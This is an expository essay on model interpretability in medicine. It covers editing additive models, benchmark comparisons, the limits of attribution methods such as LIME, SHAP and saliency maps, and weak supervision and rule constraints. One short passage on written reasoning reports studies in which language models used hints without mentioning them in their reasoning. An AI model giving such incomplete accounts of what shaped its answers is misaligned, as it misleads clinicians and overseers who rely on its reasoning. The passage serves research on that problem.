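GAM Changer is a program for making such edits on screen. The paper *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a doctor who expects the risk of dying from pneumonia to rise gradually between ages 81 and 87, and who redraws that part of the curve as a straight line. The table below illustrates this edit with invented numbers. Before the edit, the curve is flat up to 85 and then jumps. The patients have low oxygen and no asthma, the constant is −3.0, and low oxygen adds 1.5.

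| Age | Curve before the edit | Curve after the edit | Risk before | Risk after | Traced effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 35.4% | 35.4% | 0 |
| 83 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 35.4% | 40.1% | +4.7 |
| 85 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 35.4% | 45.0% | +9.6 |
| 86 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 50.0% | 47.5% | −2.5 |
| 87 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |

The edit affects only patients in this age range. It mainly raises their predicted risk but lowers it for some. GAM Changer shows the characteristics of the affected patients and updates the model's measured performance during editing. It also keeps a history where the doctor can record the reason for each change and undo changes.

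According to *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), physicians at two workshops responded very positively to an early version of GAM Changer. Two physicians on the research team used it to edit models for sepsis and pneumonia, and the team planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital. This suggests that physicians can make the edits and want to. Neither the workshops nor the examples test whether the edited models predict better for patients, and historical records could give a misleading answer, as they did for asthma.

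### Comparisons on tabular data

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning methods on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned each one extensively, using 68,500 runs in total, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on such data. This means that interpretable models do not always perform worse, though they may still do so on average.

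In a larger benchmark, *TabArena* (2025), the best version of the EBM scored lower than the leader, a neural network called RealMLP. Their ratings were 1,292 and 1,569 on Elo, the rating system used in chess. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a 400-point lead means a method should win about 91% of its comparisons. With its 277-point lead, RealMLP should do better than the EBM about 83% of the time.

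Elo counts wins but ignores their size, so *TabArena* also compares each method's error with that of the best method on each dataset. On average, the best method's error was 14.4% lower than the EBM's and 6.4% lower than RealMLP's. For datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, the error is 1 minus the AUC. If an EBM had an AUC of 0.900 on such a dataset and trailed by the average amount, the best method's AUC would be about 0.914. A bank with millions of loans might give up some explainability for that difference, while a hospital might decide that finding one pattern like asthma is worth more.

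The most accurate methods have since changed. Tabular foundation models are large networks trained in advance on many tables. Such a model typically takes a hospital's labelled records and a new patient's record as input and makes a prediction without further training. *TabAbax* (2026) includes a *TabArena* leaderboard of 99 methods, on which one of these models, Kumo-Tabular, has a rating of 1,957. In *Seldon TFM family* (2026), another model, LimiX-2-1016, ranks ahead of Kumo-Tabular. Ratings depend on which methods are compared, so these are not directly comparable with the EBM's 2025 rating. But the 14.4% figure compares the EBM with the best method on each dataset, so adding better methods can only increase it.

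These results count against Rudin's claim that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems, at least if *TabArena*'s datasets are noisy. An average over 51 datasets doesn't show whether the gains come from the noisy ones. Foundation models also don't win everywhere. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* repeats a rule of thumb from another benchmark, which favours boosted trees (long sequences of trees that correct one another's errors) for two-class datasets with more than 44,000 rows. That benchmark didn't include logistic regression, so it can't show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by using the simplest method.

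Comparisons among readable models are also scarce. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tests 16 of them, notes that most benchmarks concentrate on general-purpose methods. An analyst can measure the difference in accuracy on a particular dataset by fitting an EBM and a strong opaque model and comparing them on the same held-out cases.

### Images, sound and language

Additive models work on tables because a column such as age means the same thing in every row. A pixel's meaning changes from image to image, so a separate curve for each pixel would be useless.

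An image of two pixels is enough to show the problem. Each pixel is dark (0) or bright (1), and the model has to detect an edge, which is present when the pixels differ. An additive model gives the image the score f₁(first pixel) + f₂(second pixel). The two images with an edge have a combined score of

f₁(0) + f₂(1) + f₁(1) + f₂(0)

and the two images without an edge have exactly the same combined score, f₁(0) + f₂(0) + f₁(1) + f₂(1). No choice of curves can give both edge images a higher score than both of the others. A table for the pair would solve this tiny problem. But an X-ray with 50,176 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs, and a rib or a patch of fluid involves many pixels at once and can appear in different places.

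The same applies to sound, where one input is the air pressure at a single instant, and to language, where "no sign of pneumonia" means the opposite of "sign of pneumonia". For data like these, the argument from many good models fails because additive models of the raw inputs are far less accurate than good networks.

Rudin explains the success of networks on images differently. A picture of a chair always contains a chair, so the label isn't noisy, and there may be far fewer good models. Medical images show why both explanations matter, because radiologists can disagree about pneumonia, which makes the labels noisy, but individual pixels are still meaningless.

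An expert can sometimes supply inputs that have meaning. In the 1970s, Breiman worked on detecting chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra, which record the weights of a molecule's fragments. His team researched the typical signs of chlorine and turned them into 1,500 yes-or-no questions for a decision tree. The tree was 95% accurate both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. Concept bottleneck models apply a similar idea to images. The network first predicts named findings, then bases its final prediction on them.

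### Patterns that nobody can state

Named inputs may still leave out information. Breiman describes a program by Amit and Geman that recognised handwritten digits using thousands of small geometric features and more than 1,000 decision trees. It misread 0.7% of 50,000 test digits, which he says is close to the limit of human error. If each feature contributes a little information, any description short enough to read must omit most of it. People who accept this argument may prefer an accurate opaque model to a readable one that makes more mistakes. That seems right for digits, where anyone can check the answers.

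Giving up explainability for accuracy is harder to accept for a diagnosis. A pattern that no radiologist can put into words might be a real sign of disease that medicine has not yet described, or it might be a shortcut, such as the hospital's style of X-ray marker. Either would raise accuracy on images from the hospitals that supplied the training data. Developers of an opaque model need other evidence, such as tests on edited images, before they can treat its extra accuracy as medical knowledge. Such tests would be needed less often with a readable model, because a clinician could see the pattern and object to it.

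### Is a model with hundreds of curves still understood?

Rudin suggests that a simple model should fit on an index card or a sheet of paper, but many EBMs would not. The pneumonia data have 46 inputs, so an EBM would have up to 46 curves, and its training program would select from 1,035 possible pairs of inputs. With 300 inputs, there would be 44,850 pairs.

A clinician could still read each curve, but would probably look only at the largest contributions to a patient's prediction. The small contributions can have a larger combined effect. If 200 curves each add 0.01 to the log-odds, together they add 2, which multiplies the odds of death by about 7.4, yet none of them would appear in a list of the top ten.

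Another problem is that related inputs can make a curve misleading. Suppose a table contains each patient's age and year of birth, and all the records come from the same year. Raising the age curve for 80-year-olds and lowering the birth-year curve by the same amount for people born 80 years earlier would leave every prediction unchanged. Either curve could therefore look medically absurd even though the model's predictions are reasonable, and a clinician who corrected only that curve would make the predictions worse. Inputs that overlap less, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease, cause a milder version of the problem.

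A large additive model is thus much easier to correct and trace than to understand. Subtraction gives the exact effect of an edit whether the model has three curves or 300, but the clinician may need to read many of the other curves to judge whether the edit is a good idea.

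## What do explanations computed after training show, and when do they mislead?

A hospital that chooses an opaque network for its accuracy can still get an explanation of each prediction from a separate program, which examines how the network behaves after training. Most of these post hoc explanations are feature attributions, which give each input a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. For an X-ray, the program usually displays the scores as a heatmap over the image.

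Attribution methods calculate the scores in different ways, and the differences can be large enough to reverse a score's sign. The constructed pneumonia network with one middle unit shows how this happens:

log-odds of death = −3.0 + 1.0 (over 65) − 0.7 (asthma) + 1.5 (low oxygen) + 1.2 × max(0, asthma + low oxygen − 1)

For a patient with all three features, asthma raises the log-odds by 0.5, and a clinician might expect an attribution method to report that number.

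### LIME

LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around a single case. The program makes many altered copies of the case, deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and runs the network on each copy. It then fits a linear formula with a limited number of terms to the outputs, and those terms are the explanation. The fit gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. A copy at distance D from the original has weight exp(−D²/σ²), where the analyst chooses the width σ.

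The pneumonia patient has eight possible copies, because each of the three features is either present or removed. Here D² is the number of features removed. If σ is 1, the fitted formula gives asthma a score of +0.18. Raising σ to 2, with the same network and patient, changes the score to −0.03, because copies with normal oxygen, where asthma lowers the risk, then count for more.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear formula if the network is strongly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the formula matches the network on the altered copies and showing the user the result. Larger problems have too many possible copies to try, so LIME draws a random sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that this sampling adds uncertainty to the scores. The choice of alterations also limits what LIME can find. If a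 network labels sepia photographs as "retro", greying out one patch at a time won't reveal the reason.

LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that sorted newsgroup messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The program classified 94% of the test messages correctly, but LIME's explanation for one message highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Anyone who knew the subject could see that the program had learned a shortcut.

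### Gradients

A saliency map uses the gradient of the network's output S with respect to the inputs, ∂S/∂x, whereas training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The saliency gradient measures how fast the output would change if an input changed slightly. For the pneumonia patient, the gradient for asthma is −0.7 + 1.2 = +0.5, which matches the effect of removing asthma.

The gradient can miss an important input if the output has levelled off. Suppose a model's output rises with the amount of fluid in the lung until the output reaches its maximum. If a patient has more fluid than is needed to reach that maximum, adding or removing a little doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero even though the fluid caused the high output.

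Integrated gradients address this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. The score for input i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

where x̄ is the baseline and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. Take a patient with none of the three features as the baseline. The gradient for asthma is −0.7 along the first half of the path and +0.5 along the second half, so the score is −0.1. Age scores 1.0 and low oxygen 2.1. The three scores add up to 3.0, exactly the difference in log-odds between the two patients. But a clinician who took −0.1 to mean that asthma slightly protects this patient would be wrong.

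### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use them to divide a prediction among its inputs, a method they call SHAP. The calculation starts with no inputs known, reveals them one at a time, and records how much the expected output changes when each one is revealed. An input's score is its average change over every possible order:

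φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known.

A useful test is a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is on, and 0 otherwise. Suppose each input is on half the time, independently of the other, so the average output is 0.5. When both inputs are on, the output is 0. Revealing that either input is on leaves the expected output at 0.5, because the other is equally likely to be on or off. Revealing that the other is also on lowers it to 0, a change of −0.5. Each input is revealed second in half of the orders, so its average contribution is −0.25.

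| Case | Output | Score of first input | Score of second input | Change that would flip the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | Turn either input off |
| (0,0) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | Turn either input on |
| (1,0) | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 | Turn first off or second on |
| (0,1) | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 | Turn first on or second off |

The cases (1,1) and (0,0) get identical scores, although raising the output requires opposite changes. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell which change to make.

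Lundberg and Lee defend Shapley values with a theorem showing that only these values meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the prediction, a missing input must score zero, and an input's score must not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem applies only after someone has chosen v, the rule for handling unknown inputs, and that this choice affects the scores. If unknown inputs count as off instead of taking their average behaviour, both scores for (1,1) become 0. For the pneumonia patient, the same rule gives asthma a score of −0.1, as integrated gradients did.

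Correlated inputs make the choice harder. Suppose a model's output equals its first input, which is on half the time, and the second input always matches the first. When both are on, one version of v treats the inputs as independent and gives the first a score of 0.5 and the second 0. Another version accounts for the correlation and gives each 0.25, so an input that the model ignores gets half the credit. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the version that accounts for correlation but offer the independent one as a simpler approximation. A clinician looking at scores for wheezing and chronic lung disease would need to know which version the program used.

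Calculating Shapley values exactly also takes a lot of computation. The 46 inputs in the pneumonia data can form about 70 trillion sets, so practical programs estimate the values from a sample of those sets. Kernel SHAP, for example, fits a linear formula as LIME does, but with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived to reproduce Shapley values.

### Randomised networks

A heatmap over a photo of a bird looks convincing if it outlines the bird. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such heatmaps depend on what the network has learned. The first test replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, from the output back to the input. This destroys what the network learned, so a faithful heatmap should change. The second test trained new networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95% of them. These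 networks did no better than chance on new images, so faithful heatmaps for them should differ from those for networks trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. GradCAM uses gradients at a late layer to produce a coarser heatmap. Guided BackProp, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, failed. Its heatmaps barely changed even when all the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any training.

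The randomisation scrambled the signs of the integrated gradients scores almost as soon as it began, but the bird's outline stayed visible. The formula multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the shape of the image can show through whatever the gradient is. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake heatmaps from a network trained on random labels for legitimate ones.

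*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified gives different scores when the model's weights are randomized. This supports using these methods over Guided BackProp. But a method can pass even if its scores depend on the weights in an unhelpful way, so these tests can only rule methods out.

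### When methods disagree

Explanation methods can disagree about the same prediction, so an analyst who runs several may find no agreement to trust. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of the 25, 22 almost always ran more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They cared most about which inputs ranked highest, the order of those inputs, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. One recalled a loan refusal for which one method counted bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against.

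Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. For a network that rated defendants' risk of reoffending from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. For news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words. For images, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked patches very similarly (a correlation of 0.90), but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of slightly noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001 across pixels.

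The pneumonia patient shows why disagreement alone doesn't prove that a method has failed.

| Method | Asthma score (log-odds) | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +0.5 | Effect of a very small change for this patient |
| LIME, σ = 1 | +0.18 | Slope of a linear fit to similar patients |
| LIME, σ = 2 | −0.03 | Slope of a linear fit to a wider range of patients |
| Integrated gradients | −0.1 | Average slope on the way from a patient with none of the features |
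| Shapley value | −0.1 | Average effect of adding asthma, over all orders |

Every score is correct for its own definition, so the analyst has to know which definition fits the decision, and many apparently don't. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to roughly two dozen researchers and practitioners and asked how they would choose between them. In 86% of the answers, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

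*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree about them more often. But two methods can agree on a score that misleads the clinician, as integrated gradients and Shapley values do for asthma.

Retraining can also change an explanation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, claims to prove that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs are strongly correlated. Its proof uses the Rashomon effect, which means that equally accurate models can rely on different inputs. If a hospital replaces a network that relies mainly on wheezing with an equally accurate one that relies mainly on chronic lung disease, a faithful ranking has to change.

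### Limits on what a score can reveal

A positive score does not reliably mean that raising the input would raise the output, and a zero score does not reliably mean that the input doesn't matter, though people often read scores this way. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A complete method's scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. A linear method treats each input separately if the model adds up the inputs' effects.

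A model with one input shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose two models both predict a 30% risk of death for a patient with 90% oxygen saturation, and both predict an average risk of 20% across all patients. Completeness requires the oxygen score to equal this difference, +10 percentage points, in both models. But around 90%, one model's predicted risk could rise with oxygen while the other's falls. A clinician therefore can't tell from the score whether a small increase in oxygen would raise or lower the predicted risk.

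Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same construction works for any input of a sufficiently flexible model. If an analyst uses the score to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with an input, the success rates they can guarantee for rising and for falling models add up to at most 100%, which tossing a coin also achieves. The theorem assumes that the model can behave one way near the patient and another way elsewhere, as neural networks can. It doesn't apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer.

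This is a worst-case result, and the scores might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test cases per dataset, they checked whether the scores showed whether to increase or decrease an input to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

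A Shapley value near zero does not prove that an input has no effect. In the two-input model, both Shapley values for (1,1) are zero if unknown inputs count as off, yet changing either input flips the output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

Their alternative is to run the model on the changes that matter. Testing the effect of asthma takes one extra run, with asthma removed from the record. DeGrave and colleagues did the same with images by swapping the side markers on X-rays. The method takes far more runs when many inputs can change together. An analyst may need roughly 20,000 runs for a better than 90% chance of detecting a small effect from a ten-pixel watermark, and even this holds only if there is a limit on how sharply the output can change.

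### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

An analyst can test whether a network relies on a watermark only after thinking of that possibility. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that the analyst does not suspect. They planted signals such as a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In one experiment, every hand X-ray from a child before puberty carried a hospital tag. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding the signal to other images switched its prediction to the associated label more than 85% of the time.

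When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at tagged images, the heatmaps usually highlighted it. Heatmaps for the hand X-rays scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match. But heatmaps from networks that ignored the tag scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag does not prove that the network used it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

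The result for unsuspected shortcuts is harder to interpret. The researchers compared heatmaps of untagged hand X-rays from networks that relied on the tag with heatmaps from normal networks. For three of the four methods, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, so the heatmaps differed. But an analyst who has only one network can't make this comparison, and a heatmap of an untagged image can't highlight the tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanation methods when the shortcut is unknown, and argues that some methods may be effective after all.

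Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely do not deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). People who hadn't been warned about shortcuts gave the flawed classifiers a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made them more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifiers. Among people who had been warned, only those given a method that tests for a named concept had a median rating below 3.

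### The case for a narrower question

Defenders of these methods can cite a shortcut that heatmaps exposed after it had gone unnoticed for years. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, report that the winning program in a well-known image recognition competition often recognised horses by a copyright mark that appeared on many of the horse photographs. Neither the organisers nor the participants had noticed this. Samek and Müller argue that a single test image can be enough to reveal such a problem.

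This doesn't contradict the experiments with planted tags, because the copyright mark was visible and the researchers had heatmaps of images that contained it. A radiologist is about as likely to find a side marker, but much less likely to find a difference in image sharpness. Looking at more heatmaps helps. Samek and Müller describe a program that groups a network's heatmaps by pattern. For the horse photographs, it found four groups, two of which centred on the copyright mark. An expert can inspect a few groups without knowing in advance what to look for.

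Samek and Müller also stress that an explanation answers a particular question. For example, asking why an image looks like a car differs from asking why it looks more like a car than a truck. Some narrower questions have reliable answers. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always distinguish an input the model is sensitive to from one it is not, if the change is small enough, whereas SHAP and integrated gradients can fail even then.

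*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) uses a decision tree to stand in for an opaque model of tabular data. Experts can make their questions more precise by entering background knowledge as constraints, and they can ask about a case that is only partly described. In one example, a cup of water is in a room at −10 °C, and the tool calculates that the water is liquid if a heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. The answers follow logically from the tree, but they apply to the original model only where the two agree, so each branch comes with an estimate of how often they do.

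A useful explanation of the asthma prediction would likewise specify the comparison patient and the size of the change. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2022) caution in *Explainable Deep Learning* that practitioners can read the same heatmap differently, especially if they don't know which method produced it.

### Written reasoning from language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before giving an answer, and it often reads like an expert's account of a decision. MYCIN's explanations were also in English, but MYCIN produced them by translating a stored record of the rules it had run. A language model generates its reasoning word by word, as it does any other text, and nothing guarantees that it includes everything that affected the answer.

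Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by adding a hint to the question. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should have included it. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in about 25% of such cases and in DeepSeek R1's in about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and these rates may not hold for later ones.

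The models could easily use the hints without writing anything down, which may explain part of the result. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment in 2025 with hints so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing. Their reasoning then almost always showed that they had used the hint. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. If a model's reasoning doesn't mention a referral note, the note may still have swayed its diagnosis. A clinician who suspects this can check by deleting the note and running the model again.

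## How does expert knowledge get into a learned model?

The stage at which expert knowledge enters a model largely determines whether the model has to follow it and whether anyone can later remove it separately. Beckh, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge*, list four stages: the training data, the design of the model, the learning procedure and the finished model's output. With language models, experts can also supply text alongside the question. A clinician can delete a referral note supplied this way and rerun the model, because the note stays outside the model. Most expert knowledge goes in during training and mixes with everything else the model learns.

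### Inputs and labels

An expert can help a great deal just by choosing the inputs. Srinvasan, Bain and Coiera (2022), in *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message*, give the example of plus and minus signs scattered over a blank page. A program given only their positions can do little better than guess which sign is where. A geographer then supplies a map, which shows that every plus is a port city. With the coastline as an extra input, the program can get every sign right.

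The list of inputs clearly shows what the expert chose. To remove an input, a developer has to retrain the model without it, and the model may then use other inputs instead, such as wheezing in place of asthma.

A label records less of an expert's reasoning. The label "pneumonia" on an X-ray doesn't show which part of the image convinced the radiologist. Withdrawing the label also means retraining the model.

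### Labelling functions

Labelling thousands of cases by hand takes experts a long time. They can instead write labelling functions, short rules that each label some cases and leave the rest unlabelled. Training on quick but error-prone labels like these is called weak supervision. In *Snorkel*, Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2019) describe a weak supervision system they built at Stanford. In one application, they worked with radiologists to write 18 functions that label chest X-rays from the text reports filed with them. They then used these labels to train a network that takes only the images as input. It reached an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.76 for a network trained on hand labels.

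In a constructed example, three rules check a patient's record for signs of pneumonia. One looks for the word "consolidation", one for a prescription for antibiotics and one for a fever. Each rule votes for pneumonia if it finds its sign and against pneumonia otherwise. A program applies the rules to all the unlabelled records and stores the votes.

Next, a label model estimates how accurate each rule is. It has no correct answers to compare with, so it uses how often the rules agree. Suppose the consolidation and antibiotics rules agree on 66% of records, consolidation and fever on 58%, and antibiotics and fever on 54%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. If the rules make independent errors, and are equally accurate for patients with and without pneumonia, each of these numbers is the product of two rules' reliabilities, where a rule's reliability is twice its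 accuracy minus 1. For the consolidation rule,

reliability² = 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64

so its reliability is 0.8 (assuming it does better than chance) and its accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 70% for antibiotics and 60% for fever. Snorkel fits a more general probability model, which also handles abstentions.

The label model then weighs the votes. A rule with accuracy *a* multiplies or divides the odds of pneumonia by a / (1 − a), which is 9 for consolidation, 2.33 for antibiotics and 1.5 for fever. If the odds start even and a record mentions consolidation but neither antibiotics nor fever, the odds become 9 / (2.33 × 1.5) = 2.57, a probability of 72%. A majority vote would have labelled this patient healthy.

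Finally, the network trains on the probabilities. Its loss for this patient is 0.72 times the loss for "pneumonia" plus 0.28 times the loss for "no pneumonia", so training moves its prediction towards 72%.

Correlated rules can badly distort the estimates of each rule's accuracy. Ratner and colleagues imagine five rules that always vote the same way and are right half the time, alongside five independent rules that are right 99% of the time. A label model that assumes all ten are independent would estimate the five identical rules to be 100% accurate and the other five to be 50% accurate. Snorkel therefore searches the votes for pairs of rules that agree unusually often and accounts for their correlation.

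### The Snorkel user study

Ratner and colleagues tested Snorkel at a two-day workshop for researchers with biomedical projects, and analysed the results of 14 participants. The task was to find statements in news articles that two people were married. Participants had seven hours of instruction and practice, including about two and a half hours to write their functions. For comparison, the researchers trained models on random sets of 2,500 crowdworker labels, each equivalent to about seven hours of labelling.

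The participants' models had an average F1 score of 30.4, against 20.9 for the models trained on crowdworkers' labels. F1 combines the share of reported marriages that are real with the share of real marriages that the model finds, and a perfect score is 100. Eight of the 14 participants' models matched or beat those trained on crowdworkers' labels. Participants' scores ranged from 12.0 to 48.7, and those with the lowest scores tended to write rules that covered few of the negative cases. Most rules were simple, with a median length of two lines of code.

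The study shows that people can learn the method in a day, but it is a weak test of domain expertise because anyone can recognise a married couple in a news story and all the participants could already program. The study also didn't compare the participants' rules with labels from the same people.

A labelling function leaves a good record, because the developer keeps the rule and every vote it cast. But the votes don't show how the rule affected a particular prediction. In a project on drug side effects, all 33 functions abstained on the sentence "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration." The network still correctly identified magnesium as the cause, using patterns it had learned from sentences the functions had labelled.

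Removing one function can also change the weight of the others. If the expert in the constructed example withdraws the fever rule, the developer can only compare the other two functions, which agree 66% of the time. That rate fits reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, but also 0.64 and 0.5. The developer therefore has to estimate the accuracies again, perhaps with some hand-labelled cases, before recomputing the labels and retraining the network.

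### Constraints in the design

A developer can build an expert's rule into the structure of a model so that training cannot break it. One example is a monotonic constraint, such as "risk never falls as oxygen falls". In an additive model, the training program rejects any oxygen curve that breaks the rule.

In a network, the developer can enter a patient's oxygen saturation as the number of percentage points below 100%. Every weight between this input and the output must be zero or positive, and the function in each unit must never decrease. A larger shortfall then raises each unit's total or leaves it unchanged, so the predicted risk can't fall. The program can keep a weight from becoming negative by storing a number *v* and using *v*² as the weight.

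This guarantee holds for every input, including patients unlike any in the training data. But it only covers comparisons between patients who are identical except for their oxygen levels. Real patients usually differ in other ways too, so a patient with less oxygen may still get a lower predicted risk because of age or blood test results.

The same technique could make the clinician's asthma correction permanent. If the asthma weight in the constructed regression can't go below zero, further training on the old records can't push it back towards −0.7. But if the other weights can move, part of the asthma pattern may still shift to an input the constraint doesn't cover.

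Physical laws can be built into a network in a similar way. Suppose a network predicts how much of a day's rain runs off, evaporates or stays in the soil. It produces three positive numbers, divides each by their sum and multiplies the results by the rainfall. With 20 mm of rain and the numbers 2, 1 and 1, the prediction is 10, 5 and 5 mm. The three amounts always add up to the rainfall, but the split between them can be wrong. If water also flows in from a neighbouring valley, the law as written is incomplete, and the network's total will always leave that water out.

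Some designs use a rule only as a starting point. Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Domain Knowledge into Deep Neural Networks*, trace this idea to KBANN, a method from 1990 that turns a set of if-then rules into a network and then trains it on data. MYCIN's rule that a gram-negative, round organism is *Neisseria* could become a unit with a weight of 4 for each condition and a constant of −6. Its total is +2 when both conditions hold and −2 when only one does, so a positive total means the rule applies. If training then raises the weight for "round" to 7, a round organism alone gives +1, so the unit no longer computes the expert's rule even though it has the same label.

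The same doubt applies to more recent networks in which each neuron stands for a gene. Beckh and colleagues describe one whose neurons and connections come from biological knowledge, and they consider it easy to understand. The wiring rules out connections that biologists left out, but a biologist would still have to check that each neuron behaves like its gene after training.

### Penalties for breaking a rule

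A developer who can't build a rule into the design can add a penalty to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × penalty for breaking the rule

where λ sets how much the rule matters. This only encourages the model to follow the rule, because training trades the penalty off against accuracy on the data.

The constructed asthma model shows the trade-off. As before, 23 of 100 patients with all three features died, and the other weights are fixed. The penalty is now the square of the asthma weight when that weight is negative.

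| λ | Asthma weight after training | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.71 | 23% |
| 0.1 | −0.35 | 30% |
| 1 | −0.07 | 36% |
| 10 | −0.01 | 38% |

The weight gets closer to zero as λ grows but never reaches it. In a deep network, the penalty is usually calculated only on the training cases, so the model may break the rule on other cases even if its final penalty is zero.

Training can also penalise a network for breaking a logical rule that connects several outputs. Dash and colleagues describe the semantic loss, which is based on the negative logarithm of the probability that a model's outputs satisfy the rule. Suppose a radiologist's rule is that any X-ray showing pneumonia is also abnormal, and a network gives "pneumonia" a probability of 0.8 and "abnormal" a probability of 0.6. If the two are treated as independent, the probability of breaking the rule is 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32,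 and the loss is −ln(1 − 0.32) ≈ 0.39. The calculation needs no label, so the network can also learn from unlabelled X-rays.

The network can reduce this loss in a way the radiologist didn't intend. Raising "abnormal" to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.08, but so does lowering "pneumonia" to 0.2 and leaving "abnormal" unchanged. If the patient has pneumonia, the second change makes the outputs consistent, but the network misses the disease. Only the prediction loss on labelled cases can discourage the second change.

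The penalty formula and λ record exactly what the developer asked for. To remove the rule, the developer sets λ to zero and retrains the model from scratch. Experts can also penalise a model for relying on the wrong part of an image, but this requires them to mark the evidence.

### Rules applied to the output

A hospital can leave the network unchanged and apply a rule to its output. For example, a program could send every pneumonia patient with asthma to a doctor, whatever risk the network predicts. The rule always applies, its effect on each patient is easy to compute, and the hospital can delete it without retraining the network. But the network still contains the mistaken pattern, and the rule doesn't help groups that nobody thought of, such as patients with a history of chest pain.

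### Language models

An expert can teach a language model by demonstration. For example, a physician can write good answers to patients' questions, and further training on those answers makes the model more likely to produce similar text. Many details of the answers can influence the model, including their length and tone, even though the physician may have cared about only one of them.

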